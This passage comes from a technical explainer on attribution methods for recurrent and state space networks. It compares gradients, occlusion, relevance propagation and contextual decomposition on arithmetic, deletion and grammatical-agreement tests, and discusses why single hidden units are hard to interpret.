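$$\frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

The overlap measure compares the raw sizes of slopes and inputs, which have no common scale. Suppose the late box covers all 100 numbers at each of its 30 steps, and a map gives every value inside it a slope of 0.01 and everything else 0. The map marks the box perfectly, but its overlap is only about 0.003. We should also expect small slopes here, because with 3,000 informative values a network needs to respond only slightly to each. This may be why even the late box scored only 0.019 at 100 per cent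 accuracy.

The second measure, a distance from the ideal map, has the same weakness. Lower is better, and a blank map scores 1. The LSTM scored 0.985 on the late box, and input-cell attention scored 0.903. Some of input-cell attention's advantage may therefore come from larger slopes rather than better-placed ones.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, repeated the box tests using precision and recall. These scores depend on how the inputs rank by saliency, so the overall size of the slopes should not matter. An ordinary LSTM's scores still rose as the box moved later. This makes a bias towards late steps more plausible, although a network that fails to learn the early box would produce the same trend.

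### Rest periods in brain scans

The 2019 study also includes a test on real data that avoids most of these objections. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to tell from brain scans whether a person was doing a gambling task or a memory task. Each recording contained 38 time steps of the task followed by 10 steps of rest, with the activity of 360 brain regions at every step. Networks trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, so the rest periods contained nothing useful for telling the tasks apart.

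Of the most salient 10 per cent of inputs for the LSTM, more than 70 per cent came from the rest period, which makes up about a fifth of each recording. Removing these inputs reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent. Removing the most salient 10 per cent for the network with input-cell attention reduced that network's accuracy by 9.5 per cent.

Those two figures come from different networks, so they could differ because the networks relied on different inputs. In the third and most useful test, Ismail and colleagues took the inputs that the attention network's map had highlighted and removed them from the ordinary LSTM's data. The LSTM's accuracy fell by 6 per cent, three times as much as when they removed the inputs its own map had highlighted. The LSTM evidently relied on earlier activity that its map had ranked too low, though the slopes may still have measured sensitivity correctly.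 Removing a random tenth of the inputs would be a useful comparison, since about four fifths of them would come from the task period.

### Changing the network to get a clearer map

Input-cell attention shortens the path that the derivative has to travel. At each step, the LSTM receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far instead of only the current one. If $X_t$ is the table of inputs up to step $t$, the mixture is

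$$M_t = A_t X_t, \qquad A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big)$$

Each row of $A_t$ holds a set of weights that add up to 1 across the time steps. The network learns $W_1$ and $W_2$. In their experiments, Ismail and colleagues averaged the rows of $M_t$ into a single vector and passed it to the LSTM. The last update can use the first input directly, so the derivative doesn't have to pass through many time steps, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains for attention in general. When Ismail and colleagues applied the mixture only at the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer than in an ordinary LSTM but still vanished eventually.

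Saliency-guided training, which the 2021 paper introduced, keeps the architecture and changes the training instead. For each example $X$, it calculates the derivatives, masks the inputs with the lowest ones to make a second version $\tilde X$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss for the correct label $y$. The second measures how much the class probabilities for the masked version differ from those for the original, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The network therefore learns to give similar predictions when inputs with small gradients are masked. For text, the method replaces each low-scoring word with the previous high-scoring one, which keeps the sentence the same length.

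In the box tests, this training removed the LSTM's bias towards late steps. The results were less clear on a broader set of ten artificial data sets, where a random ranking scores 0 and higher is better. The LSTM's precision score for plain gradients went from −0.113 to −0.119, and its recall score from −0.017 to 0.019. On film reviews, removing the words that a bidirectional LSTM's gradients had highlighted reduced the predicted probability by an average of 0.240 after this training, compared with 0.200 after ordinary training. For one image classifier, this training took about three times as long as ordinary training and needed twice the memory.

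The method is also partly circular. If early words have small slopes only because they are far from the end, the procedure will tend to mask them first and train the network to rely on them less. The map would then be accurate because training had reduced the network's use of early words. The results for early boxes suggest that this doesn't always happen, but a high score for the map can't rule it out.

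Both approaches change the network instead of explaining the original one. This is acceptable for someone who is still choosing a model and is willing to use the new version. It doesn't help someone who needs to know why an existing LSTM rejected a loan application last month, because a new network may reach the same decision in a different way. In the early-box test, the two networks also differed in accuracy, because only the one with the better map had solved the problem.

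*An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025) describes temporal saliency rescaling, a remedy that doesn't change the trained network. The method masks one time step at a time and scores each step by adding up the changes across the saliency map. It then scores each feature in a similar way and multiplies the two scores. Masking is a large change, so an early step can score highly even if its gradient is close to zero. But the score measures a change in the map, not in the network's decision, and the method has to compute a new map for every step.

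### Fading in newer recurrent models

State space models, such as Mamba, are a newer family of recurrent networks. Their update multiplies the old state by numbers $A_t$ between 0 and 1, much as a forget gate does, and adds the new input. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that in one layer of such a model, the derivative of an output with respect to an earlier input shrinks at least exponentially with the distance between them. The rate depends on the largest value in $A_t$. If that value is very close to 1, the guaranteed fading is slow, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a model forgets much in practice.

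Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the effect of large changes. They trained several models to classify images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels, then added noise to the first or last 32 pixels. The table gives the share of images each model classified correctly.

| Model | No noise | Noise at the start | Noise at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.126 |
| RWKV | 0.474 | 0.466 | 0.150 |
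| H3 | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.569 |
| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.447 | 0.535 |

All three recurrent models were more sensitive to noise at the end, while the Transformer was more sensitive to noise at the start, so the first pixels did contain useful information. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter language model based on Mamba was better at retrieving a statement from a long document when the statement was near the end. A Transformer of similar size did about equally well at every position. The small derivatives for early inputs agree with both tests, so the fading appears to be largely accurate for these models.

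The design of state space models helps explain why they differ from LSTMs. In a single layer, $A_t$ depends only on the current input, so an earlier word can affect the output only through the content it left in the state, which shrinks by the same factors as the derivative. An LSTM's gates also depend on the previous hidden state, so early words can also affect the output by changing later gates. Stacking several layers gives state space models some of this ability. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that they can also favour information from the start of a text.

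Exponential fading also depends on the model's design. In *Sessa* (2026), part of the model adds a weighted average of all its earlier outputs, scaled by a factor $\gamma$, to each new input. An early word's influence can then fall as a power of the distance rather than exponentially. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and equal weights on all earlier outputs, an input keeps about 5.6 per cent of its original influence after 100 steps, compared with 0.003 per cent for a forget gate of 0.9.

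## Tests of gradient scores against known answers and rival methods

There is usually no record of the true reasons for a network's decision to check word scores against, so researchers use partial substitutes. They can train a network on a task such as subtraction, where only two inputs matter, and see whether the scores pick out those two. They can delete the highest-scoring words from a sentence and measure how much worse the prediction gets. Or they can use grammar, since a network that correctly continues a sentence with "are" instead of "is" has presumably relied on a plural noun. Plain gradients do poorly in most of these tests, but the ranking of the methods that beat them varies from test to test.

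### Occlusion, relevance propagation and contextual decomposition

Occlusion replaces a word's embedding with zeros, runs the network again and subtracts the new class score from the old one:

$$R_t = S_c(e_1,\dots,e_t,\dots,e_T) - S_c(e_1,\dots,0,\dots,e_T)$$

A variant subtracts probabilities instead of scores. In the three-word network with inputs −2, 0 and 1, removing the first word raises the output from 0.249 to 0.762, so that word's score is −0.513.

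Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the class score itself, not its slope. It starts with the whole score at the output and passes shares of it back through the network, so that the shares in each layer add up to roughly the same total. Suppose unit $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and has received relevance $R_j$. Input $i$ then gets

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

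where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by almost zero. A curve such as tanh passes its relevance back unchanged. In the last step of the three-word network, the sum inside the tanh is −0.746 from the earlier state plus 1 from the third word, or 0.254. Dividing the output of 0.249 in these proportions gives the third word 0.979 and the earlier state −0.730. All of that −0.730 goes on to the first word, because the second word is zero. On the same route, the gradient was multiplied by 0.071 at the saturated first unit, and relevance propagation skips this factor.

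An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, which the formula for sums doesn't cover. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In the first section's example, the new cell state of −0.74 was the sum of −0.76 from old content and 0.02 from new content. If that cell receives a relevance of 1.48, the old content gets 1.52, the new content gets −0.04, and the forget and input gates get nothing. The gates still affect the result because they scale the two amounts.

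In a 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues justified this rule with a Taylor expansion. They modelled the relevance of a gated signal as

$$\hat R(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\,\tanh(z_s)\,k$$

with $k$ a constant, and expanded it around the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the nearest such point has $z_s = 0$ and the same $z_g$ as before. The gate's term contains the change in $z_g$, which is zero, so the gate gets nothing. In effect, the rule compares the network with one whose signal is missing but whose gate is exactly as open as it was. That is a choice of baseline, and a word that matters because it opened the gate gets no credit under it.

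Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in 2018, splits each internal value into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen word or phrase and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. At the end of the sentence, $h_T = \beta_T + \gamma_T$, and the phrase's score is $v_c\cdot\beta_T$. The tanh function is hard to split this way because $\tanh(a+b)$ generally differs from $\tanh(a)+\tanh(b)$, so the method averages each part's effect over the possible orders of adding the parts. In the last step of the three-word network, the third word adds 0.762 if it is added first and 0.881 if it is added after the earlier state, so it gets the average, 0.822.

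| Word | Gradient×Input | Occlusion | Relevance propagation | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (−2) | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.730 | −0.573 |
| Second (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third (1) | 0.938 | 0.881 | 0.979 | 0.822 |
| Sum | 0.879 | 0.368 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

The methods give the same signs and rank the same word as most important, but their scores for the first word differ by a factor of 12. Occlusion, by definition, correctly measures the effect of removing one word, but only the last two methods give scores that add up to the output.

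Gradients and relevance can differ greatly over longer distances. For the unit in the previous section that stores its first input indefinitely, the derivative had almost vanished after 20 zeros, but relevance propagation gives that input the unit's full output of 0.96, because the zeros contribute nothing to any of the sums. Along an LSTM's cell state, however, relevance shrinks with the product of the forget gates, as the stored content does.

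### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues compared these methods in 2019 on LSTMs with a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. At each step, the network received a pair of numbers, one of which was zero. The nonzero number was in the first position at two random steps and in the second position at all the others. Depending on the task, the network had to add the two nonzero numbers from the first position or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest. This kind of task normally includes markers that point to the relevant numbers, but the researchers left them out because it is unclear what score a marker should get. They trained 50 networks for each task until the outputs were almost exact.

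Gradient×Input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and relevance propagation with the zero-gate rule all passed the addition test. Their scores had correlations above 0.999 with the two numbers, and they assigned more than 99 per cent of the total score to the right steps. Subtraction is harder because the network has to remember which number came first. A perfect method's scores would have a correlation of 1 with the first number and −1 with the second.

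| Method | First number | Second number | Share of score on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Relevance propagation, nothing to gates | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Relevance propagation, half to gates | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and perform poorly when one is missing. Occlusion also turns a step into a pair of zeros, which never occurs in the training data, so even zeroing an irrelevant number gives the network an unfamiliar input. They suspect that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates make its treatment of the activation curves inaccurate.

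Arras and colleagues left out plain gradients for performing poorly, but a plain gradient could hardly have passed the test. The slope of "first minus second" is always 1 for the first number and −1 for the second, so it can't correlate with their values. These constant slopes also make the test easy for Gradient×Input, because it is exact for linear functions and a network that subtracts accurately must be close to linear over the range it was trained on. The test therefore hardly tests for the weakness that made Gradient×Input fail in the three-word network. Arras and colleagues present it only as a minimum requirement, and it seems reasonable to distrust a method that fails on a network this small.

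Relevance propagation with the zero-gate rule can also fail. In the 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues report that its results on arithmetic get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells, perhaps because the network then uses its gates to store the numbers. They also trained a modified LSTM on a simple game in which an agent is rewarded only for coins it collects after finding a moneybag. The network learned to open an input gate once the agent had the moneybag. Relevance propagation assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, although the coins earned nothing without it. When half of the relevance was allowed to flow into the gates, the moneybag received some too.

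A modifier like "not" may work as the moneybag does, by changing what the network does with other words, and the zero-gate rule would then miss it. But the half-and-half rule failed badly on subtraction, so neither rule suits every network.

A trained network might also solve a simple task in an unexpected way, in which case the "known answer" describes the task and not the network. In 2020, Yiding Hao avoided this problem by setting the weights of LSTMs by hand, so each network's workings were known in advance. The networks solved their tasks perfectly, but all five attribution methods Hao tried failed to give the expected explanations.

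### Deleting the highest-scoring words

For real sentences, Arras and colleagues used the bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues released with their paper. It labels 46.3 per cent of test sentences correctly on the five-class task, slightly less than the paper reports. Arras and colleagues took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and scored every word for the class that human raters had chosen. They then deleted up to three words from each sentence. If the network had labelled the sentence correctly, they started with the highest-scoring word, so a good scoring method should make accuracy fall quickly. If the network had got it wrong, they started with the lowest-scoring word, which should count against the correct class, so deleting it should raise accuracy.

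They rescaled the results so that deleting random words gives 0 and deleting words by occlusion of the probability gives 100.

| Method | Highest scores deleted, correct sentences | Lowest scores deleted, wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, squared length | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Relevance propagation, nothing to gates | 97 | 49 |
| Relevance propagation, half to gates | −3 | 3 |
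| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion of the class score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion of the probability | 100 | 100 |

Plain gradients get −18 because their scores have no sign. A squared length can't be negative, so the lowest scores are near zero and belong to words that hardly affect the decision. Deleting words like "of" or "the" changes little. Random deletion does better because it sometimes removes a word that was misleading the network.

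In their 2017 paper, Arras and colleagues scored every word in the test sentences for the class "very positive". The words with the highest plain gradient scores included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", while the lowest were all short function words such as "into", "what" and "a". With relevance propagation, "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous" were near the top, and "wrong", "forgettable" and "shame" were near the bottom. Its ten highest words also included an odd one, "wall".

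The scale favours occlusion, because occlusion scores a word by removing it and measuring the change in the prediction, which is almost exactly what the test then does. A score of 97 means that relevance propagation chose words nearly as damaging as the ones occlusion chose, with one backward pass instead of a run for every word. It doesn't mean that the method found 97 per cent of the important words. In the right-hand column, part of the gap comes from explaining a single class score, rather than from how the methods trace words through the network. Occlusion itself gets only 50 there when it uses the class score, because a word can raise the correct class's score and raise another class's score even more. The other methods in the table also explain a single class score, so 50 is a fairer target for them than 100, and relevance propagation reaches it.

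Deleting words may also leave ungrammatical text, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge, though setting the embeddings to zero gave similar results. This may matter less here than usual, since Li and colleagues trained the network on phrases as well as full sentences. But a sentence missing three words is often ungrammatical, unlike a phrase from a parse tree. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from the broken grammar rather than the loss of evidence. The random deletions control for this only partly, because deleting an adjective may disrupt a sentence differently from deleting "the".

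Occlusion and contextual decomposition did very well on this test but failed subtraction, while Gradient×Input passed subtraction but scored well below them on this test. Relevance propagation with the zero-gate rule was the only method near the top in both. Several of the researchers who ran the comparison also invented that rule, so it would be good for others to repeat the result, though the researchers did publish the rule's failures too, as in the moneybag game.

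### Scores for "not good" and "very good"

Arras and colleagues then used relevance propagation to examine how the same network handles modifiers. They combined modifiers with words the network clearly recognised as positive or negative, and averaged the scores over many phrases. In the table, "not", "very", "good" and "bad" stand for groups of similar words. Each score is for the class the network predicted.

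| Phrase type | Predicted class | Average scores | Number of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | negative | "not" 2.5, "good" −1.4 | 213 |
| "very good" | very positive | "very" 1.1, "good" 4.5 | 347 |
| "very bad" | very negative | "very" 0.8, "bad" 4.3 | 173 |
| "not very good" | negative | "not" 2.74, "very" −0.34, "good" −2.00 | 1,745 |

In "not good", the negation counts towards the negative label and "good" counts against it. An intensifier supports the same class as the word it modifies, but much less strongly. Both patterns are sensible, but plain saliency can't show the first because its scores have no sign.

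The averages cover only the phrases that the network classified as expected. For "not good", Arras and colleagues used the negations "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor", having dropped others that rarely made a positive word negative. They then kept only the phrases that the network labelled negative. Before this selection, the network labelled 60 per cent of the phrases negative, 26 per cent neutral and 14 per cent positive.

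Arras and colleagues had no table entry for "not bad", because the network almost never registered the negation. When they put a negation before a negative word, 81 per cent of the phrases stayed negative, 18 per cent became very negative and only 1 per cent became neutral. This helps answer a question left open by Li and colleagues' heatmaps, whether "not bad" lay near the negative words because the network merely adds up sentiment. For negative words, the result looks like adding, since more phrases became very negative than neutral. But the network labelled the negations themselves neutral, and adding something neutral to a positive word shouldn't usually make it negative. The network seems to have learned to reverse positive words but not negative ones. Arras and colleagues think this is probably because some combinations are more common than others in the training data.

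The scores also help explain individual mistakes. The network wrongly labeled "it never fails to engage us" as negative. Relevance propagation attributed this label mostly to "fails" and little to "never", although the network responded to "never" in "never engages us". Arras and colleagues suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" overshadowed "never".

### Tests based on grammatical agreement

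Because a verb has to agree with its subject, researchers can test saliency scores on ordinary, unaltered sentences where the relevant word is known. In 2018, Poerner, Schütze and Roth took networks that predict whether the next verb will be singular or plural, and checked whether the highest-scoring word was the subject, or at least a noun of the predicted number. Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT did best, both with the rule that assigns no relevance to gates, and integrated gradients did worse than relevance propagation. These results agree with the deletion test, but they come from small models.

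Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, extended the test to much larger networks, including a three-layer LSTM with 162 million parameters. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", for example, the model should predict "are". "Companies" is a cue because it is plural, while "U.S." and "Europe" are singular and might mislead the model. A method passes if it scores at least one cue above every misleading noun. If the model predicts the wrong number, at least one misleading noun should score above every cue. Ding and Koehn ran the same kind of test on "he" and "she", with nouns for men and women.

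The model's choice of the next word depends on much more than whether that word is singular or plural, so the researchers replaced its final layer with one that predicts only number or only gender. They tried gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The table below shows the share of cases each method passed for the LSTM; guessing would pass about half. For the last two columns, they used Gradient×Input to combine the numbers in each embedding.

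| Test | Gradient length | Gradient×Input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, news sentences | 0.683 | 0.452 | 0.780 | 0.816 |
| Number, constructed sentences | 0.643 | 0.304 | 0.950 | 0.888 |
| Gender, long documents | 0.459 | 0.288 | 0.799 | 0.585 |
| Gender, constructed sentences | 0.680 | 0.403 | 0.984 | 0.881 |

Gradient×Input did worse than guessing in all four tests. It also did worse than the plain gradient's length, the opposite of their order in the deletion test. Random noise in the scores would give a pass rate near one half, so a rate of 0.304 over more than 6,000 sentences means something pushes the scores in the wrong direction. Ding and Koehn don't identify the cause. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input or along a line from a baseline removes most of the problem, so the gradient at the exact input seems unrepresentative of the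 gradients around it.

Gradient length may owe part of its better result to the preference for recent words described in the previous section. On the constructed sentences about grammatical number, it passed 90 per cent of the cases where the model predicted the wrong number and 47 per cent of those where the prediction was right. A rule that always picks the nearest noun would pass 86 and 14 per cent, respectively. Ding and Koehn also suspect that fading gradients affected the document test, where SmoothGrad passed 96 per cent of cases for a Transformer and 80 per cent for the LSTM, although the two models predicted gender about equally well.

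Agreement tests assume that the model follows the grammar. Ding and Koehn found a case in which a Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, while all three methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that wasn't the subject. The test can't show whether the methods were all wrong or the model got the right answer from the wrong noun.

Ding and Koehn therefore added a check that doesn't depend on the right answer. Replacing "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy" in a sentence should leave the pattern of scores roughly unchanged. For the LSTM's correct predictions on the constructed sentences about number, the correlation between the original and new scores was 0.74 for integrated gradients, 0.53 for Gradient×Input and 0.48 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad, the best method at finding the right noun, was thus the least stable. The scores changed even more when they trained a two-layer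 LSTM to imitate the three-layer one. On the constructed sentences about gender, the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.44 for integrated gradients and below 0.1 for the other two methods. This comparison is less convincing, because a smaller network can imitate another's predictions while computing them differently. It does suggest that a method's good result on one LSTM is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

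### Attribution for Mamba

State space models such as Mamba raise the same difficulties in a new form. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from Gradient×Input and found three places where its scores stop adding up to the output. In each place, the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

The simplest is Mamba's activation curve, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. Multiplying its slope by the input gives

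$$x\,\frac{dy}{dx} = x\,\sigma(x) + x^2\,\sigma'(x) = y + x^2\,\sigma'(x)$$

For $x = 2$, the output is 1.76 but the score is 2.18, because the second term adds 0.42. Mamba also multiplies the output of its recurrent part by a gate that depends on the same input. If both factors are proportional to the input, their product grows with its square, and Gradient×Input gives exactly twice the output. The same doubling occurred in the invented network for "not good", whose output was −1 while its two scores added up to −2.

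The largest problem is in the state update,

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ all depend on the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat these three as constants during the backward pass, and do the same with $\sigma(x)$ in the activation curve. This is the zero-gate rule again. For the final gate, however, they treat half of the product as constant, which splits the credit evenly between the gate and the signal. An even split had failed on ordinary LSTMs, but here it worked better than giving one factor everything.

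To test the result, they replaced words in order of relevance and measured how much more the class score suffered when they started with the most relevant words than when they started with the least relevant. Higher is better, and a random order scores about 0. These are the results for a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters:

| Method | Film reviews | Short biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | −0.043 | −1.434 |
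| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 |

SmoothGrad, which was very good at finding the right noun for LSTMs, did worse than a random order here. In a separate experiment on film reviews, removing MambaLRP's correction for the state update lowered its score from 1.978 to 0.577, while removing either of the other two lowered it only to 1.721 or 1.943. The much larger first drop suggests that Mamba's input-dependent updates are the main reason Gradient×Input fails on it.

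Two later methods work forwards through the network. LaTIM, which Pitorro and Treviso published in 2025, breaks Mamba's computation into contributions from each token to each other token, with a version for the scores of possible next words. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, use the fact that the final state is a plain sum once $A_t$ and $B_t$ have been computed:

$$h_T = \sum_{s=1}^{T} A_T A_{T-1}\cdots A_{s+1}\,B_s x_s$$

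Each term belongs to one input, so the division is exact within a layer, and only the step from the layers to the class score is approximate. The method needs no backward pass. Its most efficient version required 0.06 GB of extra memory for one video model, compared with 7.01 GB for a fast version of MambaLRP.

Trędowicz and colleagues tested READ only on video. On a collection of instructional clips, it was better than MambaLRP at identifying the important frames, with 0.298 against 0.253 on a deletion-based measure, but worse at identifying the important regions within them, with 0.467 against 0.564. They also found the familiar bias towards inputs close to the readout. The video model processes the frames in both directions, so the first frame comes just before the classifier reads the state. On 300 clips, MambaLRP gave the first frame the highest score 67 per cent of the time and READ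 28 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance.

READ and MambaLRP both hold $A_t$ and $B_t$ fixed, so they give an input no credit for making the network keep or discard other information.

### The choice of how to remove words

Most of these comparisons depend on removing words, and recent work suggests that how the words are removed can decide the outcome. Some newer tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this rewards methods that give higher scores. If one method gives three words the scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the rankings are identical, but the second method keeps twice as many words on average and so preserves more of the prediction. They correct for this before the test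 by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared two ways of removing words from the inputs of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the fifth of the words that an explanation method ranked highest, either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts, and counted how often the kept words preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For one Llama model, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, whether attention weights or gradients did better depended on how the words were removed. Attention weights beat the random sets 86.4 per cent of the time with deletion but only 42.6 per cent with replacement, while gradients stayed at about 83 per cent with both.

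Across 28 combinations of model and task, changing the procedure changed whether 5 attention results met Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence. With deletion, 18 of 56 results for attention and gradients were worse than random, though some by less than a percentage point. Most of the 18 were for gradients, which were often highest for function words at the start of a sentence.

These are Transformers and other recent language models, not LSTMs, and the 2019 deletion test removed at most three words per sentence, while Basu and Chakraborty removed four fifths of the text. Deleting words and zeroing their embeddings gave results that agreed, so the large differences between plain gradients and relevance propagation in the LSTM test would probably remain under a different procedure, though the difference between 92 and 97 might not.

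## What scores for single units miss

Most of the tests above scored words. Li and colleagues also wanted to know which numbers inside a network matter, and their saliency heatmaps have a separate column for each of the 60 numbers in an embedding. Reading the columns one at a time makes sense only if each number has its own role.

In a local code, one unit represents one feature, such as whether the current word is inside quotation marks. In a distributed code, a pattern over many units represents the feature, and each unit also takes part in other patterns. Ming and colleagues plotted how 600 cells of an LSTM responded to three words. "He" and "she" changed the cells in similar ways, while "for" changed them very differently, so the pattern separated the two pronouns from the preposition.

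*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that a network can't give each concept its own unit if it represents more independent concepts than it has units. Representing more features than there are units is called superposition. But units can mix features even when there are enough units for all of them, and an example with two units is enough to show the problem this causes.

### Two units that cancel

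Suppose $a$ is the sentiment of a text and $b$ is something irrelevant to it, such as its formality. A network stores them in two units and adds the units to get its score:

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = a - b, \qquad S = h_1 + h_2 = 2a$$

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

Both units respond to $b$, and the score responds to both units, yet $b$ has no effect on the score. Someone who examined only $h_1$ would find slopes of 1 from $b$ to the unit and from the unit to the score, and would wrongly conclude that formality affects the decision. The chain rule adds the paths through $h_1$ and $h_2$, which gives the correct total slope of $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$.

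Removing a unit doesn't solve this. Setting $h_1$ to zero changes the score to $a - b$, which depends on formality even though the intact network's score doesn't.

### Changing the axes

The same two-unit network can be described with different axes. Let $Q$ be a rotation, or any other change of axes that preserves lengths and angles. Applying it to both the hidden state and the readout weights leaves the score unchanged:

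$$(Qv)\cdot(Qh) = v\cdot h$$

In the example, we can replace the units with $h'_1 = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $h'_2 = (h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$. These equal $\sqrt2\,a$ and $\sqrt2\,b$, so each new unit represents one feature, and the code is now local instead of distributed. The score is still $2a$, but the readout weights change from (1, 1) to $(\sqrt2, 0)$, so the units' saliencies change from 1 and 1 to 1.41 and 0.

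This argument applies to embeddings. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain that if you multiply every word embedding by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer's weights, the network gives the same outputs with different embedding dimensions. The individual columns in Li and colleagues' saliency heatmaps therefore have no fixed meaning. Nothing in the network's design favours some axes over others, although their training method, AdaGrad, may do so because it adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

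The choice of axes can even change which word gets the higher score. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, "hate" and "movie" tied, with mean absolute derivatives of 0.5. With the new axes, their derivatives become (0.71, 0) and (0.42, 0.71), with means of 0.35 for "hate" and 0.57 for "movie". The squared lengths and the Gradient×Input scores don't change. This dependence on the axes is a good reason to avoid the mean absolute derivative, which Li and colleagues used for their sequence-to-sequence heatmap.

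### Why gates make the axes matter

Inside an LSTM, the rotation argument is weaker, because gates and activation curves act on each unit separately. Suppose the forget gates of two cells are 1 and 0, so the LSTM keeps the first cell's content and erases the second's. Under the change of axes used above, this operation becomes

$$Q\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}Q^\top = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

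Each new cell would have to receive the average of both old cells, but a forget gate can only scale its own cell. Rotating an LSTM's cell state therefore generally produces a network that is no longer an LSTM.

Storing a fact in its own cell can help an LSTM retain it for 50 words while updating other facts, but the LSTM doesn't have to store it that way. If several cells have the same forget gate value at every step, the gates scale them equally, and a fact spread across the group lasts just as long. Elhage and colleagues likewise say that unit-by-unit operations make features more likely to line up with units but don't guarantee it.

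Image networks provide the most direct evidence on whether features line up with units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with those that most strongly activated a random weighted mixture of units. The images within each set seemed to share some meaning, so the researchers concluded that single units were no more meaningful than random mixtures.

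In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this visual judgement with a count of the labelled visual concepts, such as lamps or wheels, that matched the area of an image where some unit was active. Randomly rotating a layer of 256 units reduced the count by 80 per cent, although the rotated layer contained the same information. Their test is the stronger of the two, because a person shown ten similar images can nearly always find something the images have in common. The result suggests that training aligns some features with single units, at least in image networks, but it doesn't show that those units matter more to the network's decisions.

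### Cells with a recognisable role

The best-known examples in LSTMs come from Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei's *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015). They trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code, then coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell started each line at a high value and slowly fell until the line ended, which would help predict the line break. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for about 230 characters in one passage, although training passed derivatives back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

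They also found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which a cell needs to store something for so long. But they selected the examples by looking at plots and don't report removing the quote cell to see whether the network stopped closing quotations. A clear response doesn't by itself show that a unit is important. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers studying image networks found that how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to how much the task depends on it, although interventions showed that some interpretable units do have a function.

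Li and colleagues' claim of "sharp dimensional locality" is weaker still, since it rests on heatmaps of unit values for a few phrases.

### The sentiment neuron

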